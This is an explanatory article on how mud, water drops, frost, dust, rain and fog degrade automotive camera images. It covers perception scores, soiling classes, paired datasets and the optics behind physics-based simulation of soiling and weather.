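# Lens soiling and bad weather as a test of camera perception in automated vehicles

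## Camera perception, dirty lenses and bad weather

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software needs constantly updated information about the surroundings, much of which comes from cameras. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (Eising, Horgan and Yogamani, 2021) describes cameras as the primary sensor of automated driving, partly because people designed roads for human vision. Lane markings, traffic lights and signs convey their meaning through colour and shape.

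Soiling is mud, water drops, ice or dust on a camera's lens or its cover. Adverse weather includes rain, fog, snow and spray in the air between the camera and the scene. Both degrade the image, and the neural networks that interpret it then miss or mislabel objects. Measuring how often this happens is hard because researchers can rarely record the same scene on a real road both with and without soiling or bad weather. Many therefore add the dirt or weather to clear images by computer.

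### What the cameras do

Carmakers differ in how many cameras they fit and which other sensors they add. Waymo's sixth-generation system for driverless taxis has 13 cameras, 4 lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 m (Waymo, 2024). The *Cameras* page of Tesla's Model 3 owner's manual lists two cameras at the top of the windshield, one in each door pillar, one on each front fender and one above the rear licence plate. Some cars have another on the front bumper.

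A long-range camera has a narrow view and looks far down the road. An ordinary lens rarely covers more than about 80°, according to *Surround-view Fisheye Camera Perception for Automated Driving* (Kumar, Eising and colleagues, 2022). A fisheye lens bends the incoming light enough to take in 180° or more, so four of them, at the front, the rear and on each wing mirror, cover the full circle around the car. They cover the near field, which reaches about 10 m out, and are used for parking, traffic jams and emergency braking at low speed. Parking needs precision of about 10 cm. The wide view distorts the image, so straight lines look curved and the same object looks different at the edge than in the middle.

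How dirty a camera gets depends largely on where it sits. The windshield protects the main front camera. Fisheye cameras sit outside, and *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) describes how tyres splash them with mud and the wind leaves dust on them. On its *Cameras* page, Tesla asks Cybertruck owners to clean the lenses at least weekly in wet weather and monthly in dry. Even behind glass, condensation can form inside the camera enclosures, and the car may then restrict its self-driving features until the view clears. Waymo (2026) builds cleaning systems into its sensors and relies on lidar and radar when a camera's view is limited, though its announcement includes no figures for how well this works.

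### Tasks and scores

Software runs several tasks on each image. Object detection draws a box around every car, pedestrian or cyclist and labels it. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class such as road, kerb or person. Depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance. A parking car needs all three because it has to detect a child behind the bumper, find a free strip of asphalt and estimate the distance to the wall.

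The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by their union. Suppose a car occupies 100 pixels and the network labels 80 pixels as car, 60 of them correctly. The overlap is 60, the union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, and the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes.

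Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, is much higher. If the image in the example has 10,000 pixels and the network makes no other mistakes, only 60 pixels are wrong (40 missed, 20 falsely added) and accuracy is 99.4%, even though the network missed 40% of the car. The gap also appears on real data. *Backbone Matters* (2026) compared 52 networks on the driving dataset BDD100K, and the best one reached 89.8% pixel accuracy but 62.6% mIoU. Large areas such as road and sky dominate pixel accuracy, while mIoU weights every class equally. This difference matters for dirty lenses because a single drop can hide a pedestrian but hardly any of the road.

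Detectors get a different score, mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Each box has a confidence value, and accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for a class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes two common versions. mAP@50 uses a threshold of 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which makes it stricter about position. If mud hides half a car and the predicted box covers only the visible half, the detection may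 pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.75.

Neither score has an obvious pass mark. In *GTR* (2026), the strongest real-time detector reaches an average precision of 59.4 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, which is a very good result. On Cityscapes, a standard set of street images, *Reload-Mamba* (2026) reports 83.2% mIoU for its own network and 76.2% for a much smaller one. Uřičář and colleagues got only 38.1% on clean Cityscapes images in their soiling experiments. According to *Reload-Mamba*, results on this dataset depend heavily on image cropping, the training split and extra data, so comparing scores from different laboratories is not very informative. The drop from clean to degraded images within one set-up is more useful.

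### Dirt on the lens and weather in the air

Soiling and adverse weather can produce similar-looking images, but *Let's Get Dirty* gives three reasons to treat them as separate problems. First, a cleaning system can remove soiling with a water spray or ultrasonic hardware, whereas nothing on the car can remove fog. Second, soiling tends to stay in place across frames. Dried mud covers the same pixels for minutes, and water drops mostly sit still or move slowly, while falling rain and snow look different in every frame. Third, soiling can be more severe, since a lump of mud can block the camera completely. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) treats cleaning as the main difference.

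Raindrops that stay in place on the glass are easier to label in video. *Raindrops on Windshield* (2021) labelled 8,190 frames from a moving car by outlining each drop by hand where it first appeared and copying the outline to later frames for as long as the drop stayed put, with new labels drawn only on every 50th to 100th image. This method would not work for falling snow, because the flakes keep moving.

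Soiling also differs from bad weather in that it lies in front of the whole scene, so an experimenter can add it to an existing picture. *Rainy screens* (2020) does this physically, by photographing existing images on a screen with water in front of the camera. The method works for anything that sticks to the lens, but it cannot reproduce how heavy snow or wind changes the look of objects in the scene.

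On a wet motorway, rain fills the air and lands on the lens at the same time, so testers cannot tell from a low score which of the two caused it.

### Four classes of soiling

Researchers label soiling by how much of the scene remains visible, not by what the substance is. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) used two classes, opaque and transparent. Water can be opaque under this definition, and they saw this often enough in their recordings to keep it. Later work uses four classes. In *Ensemble-based Semi-supervised Learning to Improve Noisy Soiling Annotations in Autonomous Driving*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2021) separate transparent from semi-transparent by whether a person can recognise an object through the blur. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found this test too vague and proposed the more precise version below in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance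 Systems*.

| Class | What remains of the scene | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Everything | No soiling |
| Transparent | Tones shift or objects blur, but lines and structure hold | A thin deposit of dust |
| Semi-transparent | Lines bend or colours become unrecognisable, but objects stay distinguishable | More dust, water drops |
| Opaque | Nothing | Mud, leaves, a strongly distorting drop |

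Networks classify clear and opaque areas of the image more accurately than transparent and semi-transparent ones. Das and colleagues trained a network to classify rectangular tiles of the image. It correctly classified 91% of clear tiles and 89% of opaque tiles but only 58% of transparent tiles, and it misclassified another 24% of the transparent tiles as semi-transparent. Per-pixel results in the 2021 study follow the same pattern, with an IoU of 94% for clear, 81% for opaque, 50% for semi-transparent and 36% for transparent.

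Part of that weakness lies in the labels. Beránek and colleagues inspected the 5,000 public soiling images of WoodScape, a fisheye dataset from the car-parts supplier Valeo. They found plainly wrong labels on 685 images, ambiguous labels on another 519, and inconsistently applied class definitions on about 1,375. In the 2021 study, Uřičář and colleagues scored the same network against labels refined by an ensemble of networks, and its IoU for transparent soiling rose from 36% to 52%. Some of that gain may only reflect agreement between networks. But three human annotators also preferred the refined labels in 43% of cases and the manual ones in 15%.

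### Perturbation tests and clean-soiled pairs

A perturbation test changes the input in a controlled way, keeps the scene the same and measures how the output changes. For example, *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026) tests the same detectors on six simulated traffic scenes, each in a clean version and ten versions with increasing mud cover. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tests models that turn camera images into driving decisions. It runs every scene under eleven conditions, including glare, fog and rain, with severity set on a scale from 1 to 5. Some conditions affect all four frames that the model receives and others affect only the latest one, so the test can distinguish a lasting fault from a sudden one.

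Testing how lens soiling affects camera perception requires clean-soiled pairs, two images of the same scene that differ only in the soiling. Without them, a comparison of muddy drives in November with clean drives in July would also include the effects of different light, traffic and foliage. Pairs also make it possible to label soiled images using their clean versions. In *CLP*, Park, Choi and colleagues considered pixel labels drawn on heavily degraded images unreliable, so they labelled the clean image and reused the labels for its dirty counterparts.

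Ordinary road recordings contain almost no pairs of clean and soiled images of the same scene. Soiling is fairly rare, so teams have to produce it. The drivers who recorded data for *Let's Get Dirty* put dirt on the lens, drove for a while and repeated the process. Because traffic never repeats itself exactly, they still had no clean version of the same images and couldn't measure the dirt's effect. The edges of the soiling were also so fuzzy that human annotators struggled to tell where it ended.

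People have found ways to photograph real pairs of clean and soiled images, but each method has had drawbacks. For *Desoiling Dataset*, Uřičář, Uličný and colleagues mounted four cameras side by side on a car's trunk and always kept one clean. They recorded more than 40 one-minute videos from the moving car, but only on a single test track at no more than 20 km/h, and the viewpoint differed slightly between cameras. Because they had no true labels, they used the network's output on the clean image as the reference. This comparison measures how much the output changes, but it can hide errors, such as a pedestrian whom the network misses in both images.

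Other researchers photographed static scenes instead. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) uses a remote control to swap two identical glass plates, one clean and one dirty, in front of a camera on a tripod, under constant light and against a static background. Park and colleagues judged collection with vehicles too costly to scale, so they used a smartphone in a 3D-printed holder to photograph 300 unchanging scenes through clean and contaminated glass. Paired weather images have the same limitation, because the things a car most needs to avoid move between photographs. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026) describes WeatherProof, a dataset of more than 174,000 images in pairs that share nearly the same scene. Its ten classes include trees, roads, buildings and sky, but no vehicles or pedestrians.

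### The blending formula

Synthetic soiling gets around this by starting from a clean image and painting the dirt on. The usual recipe is a weighted average, which *Let's Get Dirty* applies to dirt from a generative network:

image = (1 − m) × clean + m × contaminant

Here m is the value of the soiling mask at a pixel, from 0 (no soiling) to 1 (full cover). If the pixel has brightness 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and the mud has brightness 60, the result at m = 0.5 is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 60 = 130, and at m = 1 it is 60, because only the mud is left.

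Half-covered regions are also hard for a network because mud reduces the contrast that makes edges visible. By the same formula, a darker pixel of brightness 100 next to the first one, under the same film of mud, becomes 80, so the difference between the two shrinks from 100 to 50. In general, the mud multiplies contrast by 1 − m.

Pixels where m = 0 are unchanged, which is useful for testing. The clean and soiled images match everywhere outside the dirt, the labels of the clean image still apply, and the mask shows where the dirt is, so nobody has to outline it. Uřičář and colleagues blur the mask slightly before blending because the edges of real soiling are usually semi-transparent.

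A weighted average describes dried mud fairly well, but not a water drop, which bends light and fills the pixels it covers with scenery from elsewhere in the view. Uřičář and colleagues did not expect their simple version to work smoothly for raindrops or snow.

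## How mud, water drops, ice and dust on the lens change the image

Most soiling reaches the lens through the air. Tyres fling up mud and dirty water, wind carries dust, and a moving car drives into the rain. Where the dirt and water land depends on how air flows around the car. *A Multivariable Model for Predicting Automotive LiDAR Visibility Under Driving-In-Rain Conditions* (2026) reviews research in which vortices affected how drops stuck to side mirrors, and small changes in a car's shape changed where dirt settled on its tailgate. Fisheye cameras are mounted in both places. Hamidi used flow simulations and experiments to study water on a side-view camera in *Water Contamination of a Side View Camera Monitoring System*.

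More rain hits a forward-facing lens as the vehicle drives faster. Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab (2022), in *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances*, used a small wind tunnel to expose a camera to the rain that a forward-facing surface meets on the road. They set the rain intensity at 1.4 times the natural rainfall for 50 km/h, 4 times for 75 km/h and 10 times for 100 km/h. At these settings, light rain on a motorway wets the lens about as much as heavy rain in town (33.5 against 32.7 mm per hour). The exact multipliers are somewhat uncertain, because they rise about sevenfold between 50 and 100 km/h, while a surface that only swept up the drops in its path would meet twice as much rain.

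Water vapour condenses on the lens when the glass is colder than the moist air around it, for example when a cold car enters a humid garage. Below freezing, the vapour forms frost, and any drops already on the lens turn to ice.

Mud, dust and ice stay on the lens until something removes them, but water drops stay only while they are small. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces*, found that drops slid off upright glass when they were larger than 10 microlitres (cubic millimetres) on uncoated glass, or 5 microlitres on a water-repelling coating. Once they had sprayed on more than 1.25 millilitres in total, drops merged, ran down the glass and swept others away. Rain therefore removes some of the drops it leaves on a lens, and the pattern of drops can change abruptly.

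### Why a speck becomes a soft shadow

A speck of dirt on the lens rarely appears as a speck in the image, because light from each point of the scene enters through the whole aperture, the opening that admits light to the camera, and the lens focuses it onto one pixel. Light from a distant point arrives as a parallel beam as wide as the aperture. A speck narrower than the beam blocks only part of it, and the rest still forms a sharp picture.

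If the aperture is 2 mm across, the beam has a cross-section of π × 1² = 3.14 mm². An opaque round speck 1 mm across has an area of π × 0.5² = 0.79 mm², so it removes at most 0.79/3.14, or 25%, of the light. In the blending formula, m therefore never exceeds 0.25 for this speck, even though the speck is opaque. A 2 mm speck could block the whole beam.

NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) uses this geometry to add artificial dust to test images. The model dims each pixel by the share of its beam that the particles occupy. A particle smaller than the beam casts a shadow in the shape of the aperture, usually a circle, whatever the particle's own shape. Reg Willson of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory computed such shadows for three aperture settings, and they resembled those in real photographs of a white target taken through a dusty lens.

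The closer the dirt is to the aperture, the wider the angle over which its shadow spreads. Pixels that look in different directions receive beams that cross the glass in different places. At the edge of a large patch of mud, a beam goes from fully clear to fully blocked as it shifts by its own width, 2 mm. If the glass is 5 mm from the aperture, the blurred edge in the image spans 2 × arctan(1/5), or about 23°. At 50 mm it spans 2 × arctan(1/50), or about 2.3°. At half its full depth, the shadow of the 1 mm speck is roughly as wide as this blurred edge.

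| Distance from aperture to dirt | Width of the blurred edge | The same in pixels, at 10 pixels per degree | Width of a 3 mm lump of mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm (on a small lens) | 23° | 230 | 33° |
| 50 mm (on a separate cover) | 2.3° | 23 | 3.4° |
| 300 mm (on a windscreen) | 0.4° | 4 | 0.6° |

A camera behind a cover or windscreen therefore gets smaller and sharper blemishes from the same dirt. It also looks through a larger area of glass. With a 60° view, this area is about 8 mm wide at 5 mm from the lens but 60 mm wide at 50 mm, so many more specks are in view. If the dirt is evenly spread, the average loss of light at either distance is about equal to the share of the glass that the dirt covers. Dirt near the lens causes faint, broad shading, while dirt further away shows up as separate spots.

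Whether dirt interferes less with recognition on the lens or on the windscreen depends on the object. A lump 3 mm across on the outer lens of a fisheye camera can hide a parked car. On a windscreen, the same lump spans 0.6°, about the width of a pedestrian 50 m away. Real contamination is also uneven. When Park and colleagues placed dirty glass 0, 1, 3 and 5 cm from a lens, the position and extent of the mud and drops often mattered more than the distance.

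### Water drops as small lenses

Water blocks hardly any light but sends it elsewhere. Light bends as it passes from water into air, according to Snell's law:

1.33 × sin(angle in water) = sin(angle in air)

Both angles are measured from the perpendicular to the surface, and 1.33 is the refractive index of water. A ray that meets the surface from inside the water at 30° leaves at 42°, and one at 45° leaves at 70°. Beyond about 49° the equation has no solution, and the surface reflects all the light back into the water, which is called total internal reflection.

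Light passing through a drop is easiest to trace backwards, from the camera outwards. If a drop shaped like half a sphere sits on an upright cover, a ray travelling straight ahead enters through its flat back. In the middle of the drop, the ray meets the curved front at a right angle and does not bend. Three quarters of the way to the rim, it meets the surface at about 49° and leaves almost along it, some 41° from its original direction. The same happens on the other side, so the drop forms an upside-down image of a field about 83° wide within its own outline. In the outer quarter of the radius, which makes up 44% of the drop's face, the ray undergoes total internal reflection, which often leaves a dark rim.

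A drop in mid-air gathers light from an even wider angle. Hasirlioglu and Riener (2019), in *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions*, cite earlier work by Garg and Nayar that put its field of view at about 165°. In both cases, the brightness of a drop depends only partly on what is directly behind it. A drop in front of a dark lorry can look bright because it collects light from the sky, and at night it can collect light from headlights well to the side. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, halogen lamps next to the camera turned parts of the image yellow.

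When a camera is focused on the road, its aperture blurs the miniature scene in a water drop into a patch of mixed colours, just as it blurs the edge of mud. If the drop is narrower than the aperture, some light still passes beside it, and the pixel records a sharp view overlaid with stray light. If the drop is wider, the blurred patch completely replaces the view at the drop's centre.

### Drop size and the surface of the glass

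The shape of a drop depends on how strongly the glass attracts water. The contact angle is the angle between the glass and the drop's surface at the rim, measured inside the water. Drops spread out on hydrophilic (water-attracting) glass, where the contact angle is below 90°, and bead up on hydrophobic (water-repelling) glass, where it is above 90°.

Kim and colleagues measured a water contact angle of 66° on uncoated cover glass and 112.5° on glass with a hydrophobic coating. If gravity is ignored and the drop is treated as a sphere cut off by a plane, a 3-microlitre drop spreads to 2.7 mm across on the uncoated glass. On the coated glass it is only about 1.9 mm across at its widest, so it hides half as much area. With a 2 mm aperture, the drop on uncoated glass can fill the whole beam, while the one on coated glass is slightly too small to do so.

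Their measurements are consistent with this. They placed single drops of 1 to 10 microlitres in front of a camera and photographed a slanted black-and-white edge. They measured sharpness as MTF50, the fineness of detail at which the camera still records half of the original contrast. The drops reduced MTF50 by no more than about 20% on the coated glass and by over 60% on average on the uncoated glass. When they sprayed 1 millilitre of water over each surface, drops covered 44% of the coated glass and 55% of the uncoated glass. On the uncoated glass, MTF50 was close to zero even with half that amount of water.

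Pao and colleagues divided their images into a grid of 9 by 7 tiles and used a neural network to judge which tiles were in focus. Larger drops blurred their surroundings more strongly than small, dense ones but left clear areas in between. The small drops affected more of the image and lowered its overall contrast. Few tiles stayed in focus with heavy rain at 100 km/h. However, the drops struck the cover at only 25 to 32 km/h, so the tunnel reproduced the amount of water at motorway speed but not the force of the impact, which affects how drops break up and spread.

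This comparison doesn't show that a water-repelling surface is best, because it leaves out strongly hydrophilic surfaces. Glass with a contact angle of 66° is only mildly hydrophilic, and drops on it still have curved, irregular surfaces that bend light. A strongly hydrophilic coating spreads water into an even film, which bends light far less. TeachEngineering's *Wetting and Contact Angle* describes how anti-fog coatings keep glass transparent in this way. Konica Minolta advertises such a coating for cameras in rain in *High-durability hydrophilic coating technology for lens surfaces*, but acknowledges that many conventional hydrophilic coatings lose their affinity for water over time.

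Other sensors complicate the choice of surface further. In the wind-tunnel tests of *Driving in the Rain*, hydrophilic surfaces worked better for lidar than hydrophobic ones, but lidar results did not necessarily match camera results. Pao's group also compared both kinds of surface for cameras in 2024, but Kim and colleagues point out that the detection test used a single stop sign. For cameras, the evidence so far favours beading over half-spread drops but doesn't settle whether beading is better than a durable film.

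### Frost, condensation and dust as scattering layers

Condensation consists of droplets far narrower than the aperture. A droplet 0.1 mm across covers 0.25% of the cross-section of a 2 mm beam, so it leaves no visible spot, but thousands of them together scatter light in all directions and blur the whole image. This explains why Park and colleagues, who steamed their glass plates with hot water, found condensation fairly uniform at every distance from the lens.

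Frost works in a similar way, except that light bends and reflects at the faces of ice crystals. Less light passes undisturbed as the frost thickens. If one thin layer lets 74% through, two layers let through 0.74² = 55%, and ten let through only 5%. Ice absorbs little visible light, so most of the missing light reappears as a white glow over other parts of the image. Under the usual soiling classes, thin frost is semi-transparent and thick frost is opaque. Less experimental evidence exists for frost than for water, and the dataset of Park and colleagues contains no frost.

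Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe dirt of this kind with a formula that has two parts:

image = a × scene + c × b

Here a is the share of light from the scene that gets past the dirt to a given pixel. The second part is scattered light, where b is how strongly the dirt scatters light to that pixel and c is the total outside light that falls on the lens. Both a and b vary smoothly across the image because the dirt is out of focus. The scene stays sharp wherever a is above zero, so edges often remain faintly visible through a dirty lens.

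To check the formula, researchers projected a shifting checkerboard onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares gave off no light, so any light the camera recorded there came from scattering. The scattered light depended on the pattern of the dirt and the total illumination, regardless of what was behind the dirt. Images calculated on this assumption differed from the measured ones by 0.6% on average.

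A dusty lens can seem harmless until the sun is low, because the dust then adds much more light to the image (a larger c). Suppose the dust blocks only 10% of the light from the scene, and two neighbouring areas have brightness 100 and 40. Under an overcast sky the dust adds 10 to both, so the camera records 100 and 46. With the sun shining on the lens it might add 100, which gives 190 and 136. If the camera then halves its exposure to avoid overloading the sensor, the values become 95 and 68. The difference between the two areas has shrunk from 60 in the scene to 27 in the image.

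*Scattering from Particulate Contaminants* includes an example in which dust on a camera's optics scattered sunlight into the image even though the sun was outside the field of view. Gu and colleagues note that c is often greater than the average brightness of the image, because the lens receives light from a much wider area than the sensor records. They also warn that the simple form of their formula fails when light comes very unevenly from different directions. A low sun produces such uneven light, so their 0.6% figure should not be applied to it.

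### Drawing drops by ray tracing

Mud needs little more than a blurred mask, but a convincing drop needs the surrounding scene. Ray tracing, which follows rays of light through a virtual scene, supplies it. An influential early example for vehicles comes from von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2018), in *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields for Robustness Verification*, who added drops to existing street photographs as follows:

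1. They calculated the distance of every pixel from a pair of stereo images and turned the photograph into a cloud of up to two million coloured points in space.
2. They placed a virtual windscreen in front of the camera, 30 cm away in their example and tilted to 27° from the horizontal, and scattered drops on it. Each drop was a sphere cut off by the glass, with an average radius of 1.5 mm.
3. They sent a ray from the camera through every pixel. Where the ray missed all drops, the pixel kept its original colour.
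4. Where it hit a drop, they bent it at the flat back and again at the curved front by Snell's law. If total internal reflection occurred, they followed the reflected ray but ignored any further reflections.
5. They gave the pixel the colour of the point closest to the outgoing ray.
6. They blurred the finished drops with a disk-shaped filter to imitate the lack of focus.

The fifth step needed a correction. Points on distant surfaces lie further apart, so a ray towards the sky could pass between them and pick up the colour of a traffic sign it had narrowly missed. Dividing each distance by the depth of the point largely fixed this. To test the method, they redrew a whole photograph from its point cloud without any drops. The typical error was about 8 brightness levels out of 255, with most of the error at the edges of objects.

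The simulation still simplifies the drops by making them perfectly round, whereas gravity flattens and distorts large ones, and Kim and colleagues saw irregular outlines on uncoated glass. The printed formula for a drop's height uses the diameter where it should use the radius. If the software did the same, the drops were twice as tall as they should be. The point cloud contains only what the camera recorded, so a ray that leaves the drop at a steep angle and points outside the frame is matched to the nearest point inside it, even if the ray would really reach the sky or a headlight.

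Adding rendered water drops to 450 images from the driving dataset KITTI lowered a detector's mAP only from 81.8% to 80.6%, though the score for pedestrians fell from 55.2% to 51.2%. A small loss is to be expected, since a 3 mm drop on a windscreen 30 cm from the camera covers just 0.6° of the view. The result doesn't show that the loss would be as small with drops directly on a fisheye lens. Rendering was slow, taking about three minutes per image on a desktop processor when the drops were large and numerous.

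### A large dataset of rendered drops

Hao, You and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal*, used a simpler form of ray tracing to produce about 30,000 training images and 1,525 test images. They wanted pairs of clean and soiled images to train a network to remove drops. An earlier collection had only 1,119 real pairs, which were photographed through wet glass in fine weather and had no masks.

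They took clean street scenes from Cityscapes and treated each photograph as a flat backdrop 8 to 15 m from the camera, without reconstructing distances. A tilted pane of glass 20 to 40 cm from the camera carries 50 to 70 drops, again cut from spheres. A ray that hits a drop bends twice and takes its colour from the point where it meets the backdrop. Where total internal reflection occurs, the pixel turns black, which imitates the dark rims of real drops. A disk filter 7 to 20 pixels wide then blurs the drops. The program also outputs a soiling mask for each image.

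That mask has only two values, drop or no drop, so it leaves out the soft rim where light from the drop mixes with light from the scene. This rim is a large part of how a defocused drop looks.

The drops are also very large. The stated radius of the spheres is 0.8 to 1.5 cm and the contact angle is 30° to 45°, which makes the drops flatter than those Kim and colleagues measured on uncoated glass. The smallest would have a volume of about 28 microlitres, almost three times the volume at which drops slid off upright glass. A sloping windscreen can hold somewhat larger drops, but a lens cover could not keep 50 of these in place. A network trained on the set found the drops in the test images with an average precision of 0.997, probably partly because they are so alike.

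The removal results are dated because Hao and colleagues compared their network only with methods from 2018 or earlier. The dataset is still a useful, clear example of how to derive masks from physics.

### What rule-based overlays leave out

Much synthetic soiling comes from fixed rules applied to the pixels rather than from ray tracing. Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception*, warping dashcam images from South Africa with smooth random patterns and adding fog and sun glare. Their glare is a soft bright disk, placed at random in the upper part of the image, that raises brightness by up to about 150 levels at its centre. The method needs little computation and works on ordinary footage, but the glare appears whether or not the sun is there, and dirt on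 the lens has no effect on it.

Overlays of mud or dust have the same weakness in a less obvious form. If a = 1 − m, the blending formula differs from the formula of Gu and colleagues only in that it adds a contaminant of fixed brightness, while theirs adds scattered light that increases with the light outside. An overlay tuned on a cloudy day will therefore greatly understate how much the same dust degrades the image at sunset. Park and colleagues likewise criticise earlier synthetic soiling for failing to reproduce real occlusion, blur and scattering.

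The rules also often leave the width of the blurred edge to personal judgement. It should be based on the aperture and the distance to the glass. A mask made for a windscreen camera will be far too sharp for dirt directly on a fisheye lens. In video, plain water overlays also don't show drops sliding and merging.

Better rules can fix the edges and part of the motion. The missing light is harder to add, because a photograph doesn't record the sun or headlights outside its frame. A fully simulated scene includes these light sources, so the renderer can calculate how much of their light the dirt would scatter into the camera.

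## How rain, fog and snow in the air change the image, and how physics simulates them

Rain, fog and snow fill the space between the camera and the scene, so their effect depends on distance, and a simulator needs the distance to the object at each pixel. Dirt on a lens, by contrast, hides the same pixels whether the object behind it is near or far. The effect of weather also depends on particle size. Garg and Nayar's *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop* gives the size of fog droplets as 1 to 10 micrometres. A camera cannot pick out single droplets that small, so fog looks smooth and steady. Raindrops are roughly a thousand times wider, and each can leave its own mark on the image.

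### The fog law

Fog droplets scatter away part of the light that travels from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which adds a pale veil known as airlight. Koschmieder's law combines the two effects:

observed = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t)

t = exp(−β × distance)

Here t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β (per metre) describes how dense the fog is. The upper formula has the same form as the blending formula for soiling, with 1 − t in place of the mask value m, and 1 − t increases with each object's distance.

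Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t has fallen to 5%, about the lowest contrast a person can see. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is close to 3/β. If β is 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 m, and an object 50 m away keeps exp(−0.03 × 50), or 22%, of its contrast. If a pedestrian of brightness 50 stands at that distance in front of a wall of brightness 150, and the airlight has brightness 200, the camera records 167 for the pedestrian and 189 for the wall. The difference between them shrinks from 100 to 22.

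| β per metre | Visibility | Contrast left at 10 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |

*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) used these five values of β to produce foggy street images. All five count as fog under the official definition, which requires visibility below 1 km. A parking camera captures objects within about 10 m, which keep most of their contrast in all but the densest fog. A long-range camera on the same car may pick up almost nothing beyond 100 m.

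In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) applied the law to clear-weather driving photographs, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) still uses it. The method needs the clear image, the colour of the airlight and the distance of every pixel, and an error in any of these is visible in the simulated fog. If the software places a pole at 50 m when it is really 25 m away, the pole keeps 22% of its contrast instead of 47%. In the 2019 study, the software took the airlight colour from a blue pixel when the sky was cloudless, which gave the fog a bluish tint.

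The law also assumes that fog is equally dense everywhere and that one uniform light fills it. Neither assumption holds at night, when headlights and street lamps make bright cones in the fog. *SynFog* (2024) therefore simulates the light and the camera in full three-dimensional scenes. It renders each scene under skylight alone and with street lamps and vehicle lights added, in each case without fog and at three fog densities.

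### Raindrops and their streaks

Small raindrops far outnumber large ones. Simulators commonly use the Marshall-Palmer distribution, in which the number of drops falls exponentially with diameter, and falls less steeply in heavier rain. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution Rainy Image Synthesis*, give it as:

density of drops = 8,000,000 × exp(−4100 × R^(−0.21) × D)

R is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and D is the drop diameter in metres. At 30 mm per hour, the calculated total is about 540 drops wider than 1 mm in each cubic metre of air, of which only 10 are wider than 3 mm. At 100 mm per hour, the number wider than 1 mm doubles, but the number wider than 3 mm rises almost fivefold, to 48, so heavier rain has a larger share of large drops as well as more drops overall.

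Larger drops also fall faster. Zhou and colleagues use a speed of 130 × √D m/s, where D is the drop's diameter in metres, so a drop 2.5 mm across falls at 6.5 m/s. If the camera's shutter stays open for 10 milliseconds, the drop falls 65 mm and appears as a streak. At a distance of 1 m, a camera with 10 pixels per degree records a streak about 37 pixels long and 1.4 pixels wide.

The streak is faint because the drop passes each point quickly. A drop 2.5 mm wide, falling at 6.5 m/s, takes about 0.4 milliseconds to fall by its own width, so it covers any point of the streak for only 4% of the exposure, and the camera records the background for the rest. With a 2-millisecond exposure, the streak is only 13 mm long, but the drop covers each point for 19% of the time.

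Researchers at Columbia University measured this effect by varying the exposure time from 8 to 125 milliseconds. The visibility of rain fell in proportion to one over the square root of the exposure time, so at the longest exposure it was about a quarter of its value at the shortest. A single streak fades faster than that, but more drops cross each pixel during a long exposure. Visibility also depends on the aperture and focus distance, so rain in the same shower can look quite different to two cameras.

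A moving car adds its own speed to the drop's motion relative to the camera. At 100 km/h the car covers 278 mm in 10 milliseconds, more than four times the distance that the drop falls. Drops to the side of the car leave long, slanted streaks, while those straight ahead come towards the lens and leave short ones.

Garg and Nayar checked their formulas for the light that a drop gathers from its surroundings by photographing an acrylic ball in front of a light box. The predicted image differed from the photograph by about 3 brightness levels out of 256. Falling drops lack the dark rim that many drops on glass have, because light that enters a sphere from outside cannot undergo total internal reflection.

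### Why distant rain looks like fog, and what wet roads add

A drop 2.5 mm across is narrower than one pixel of the camera described above once it is more than 1.4 m away. Further out, the light reaching each pixel passes through many drops, which together weaken the light from behind and add scattered light, as fog does. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019), only 1.24% of the drops in rain of 50 mm per hour were wide enough to cover a pixel, even though the simulated camera had a narrower field of view than a fisheye.

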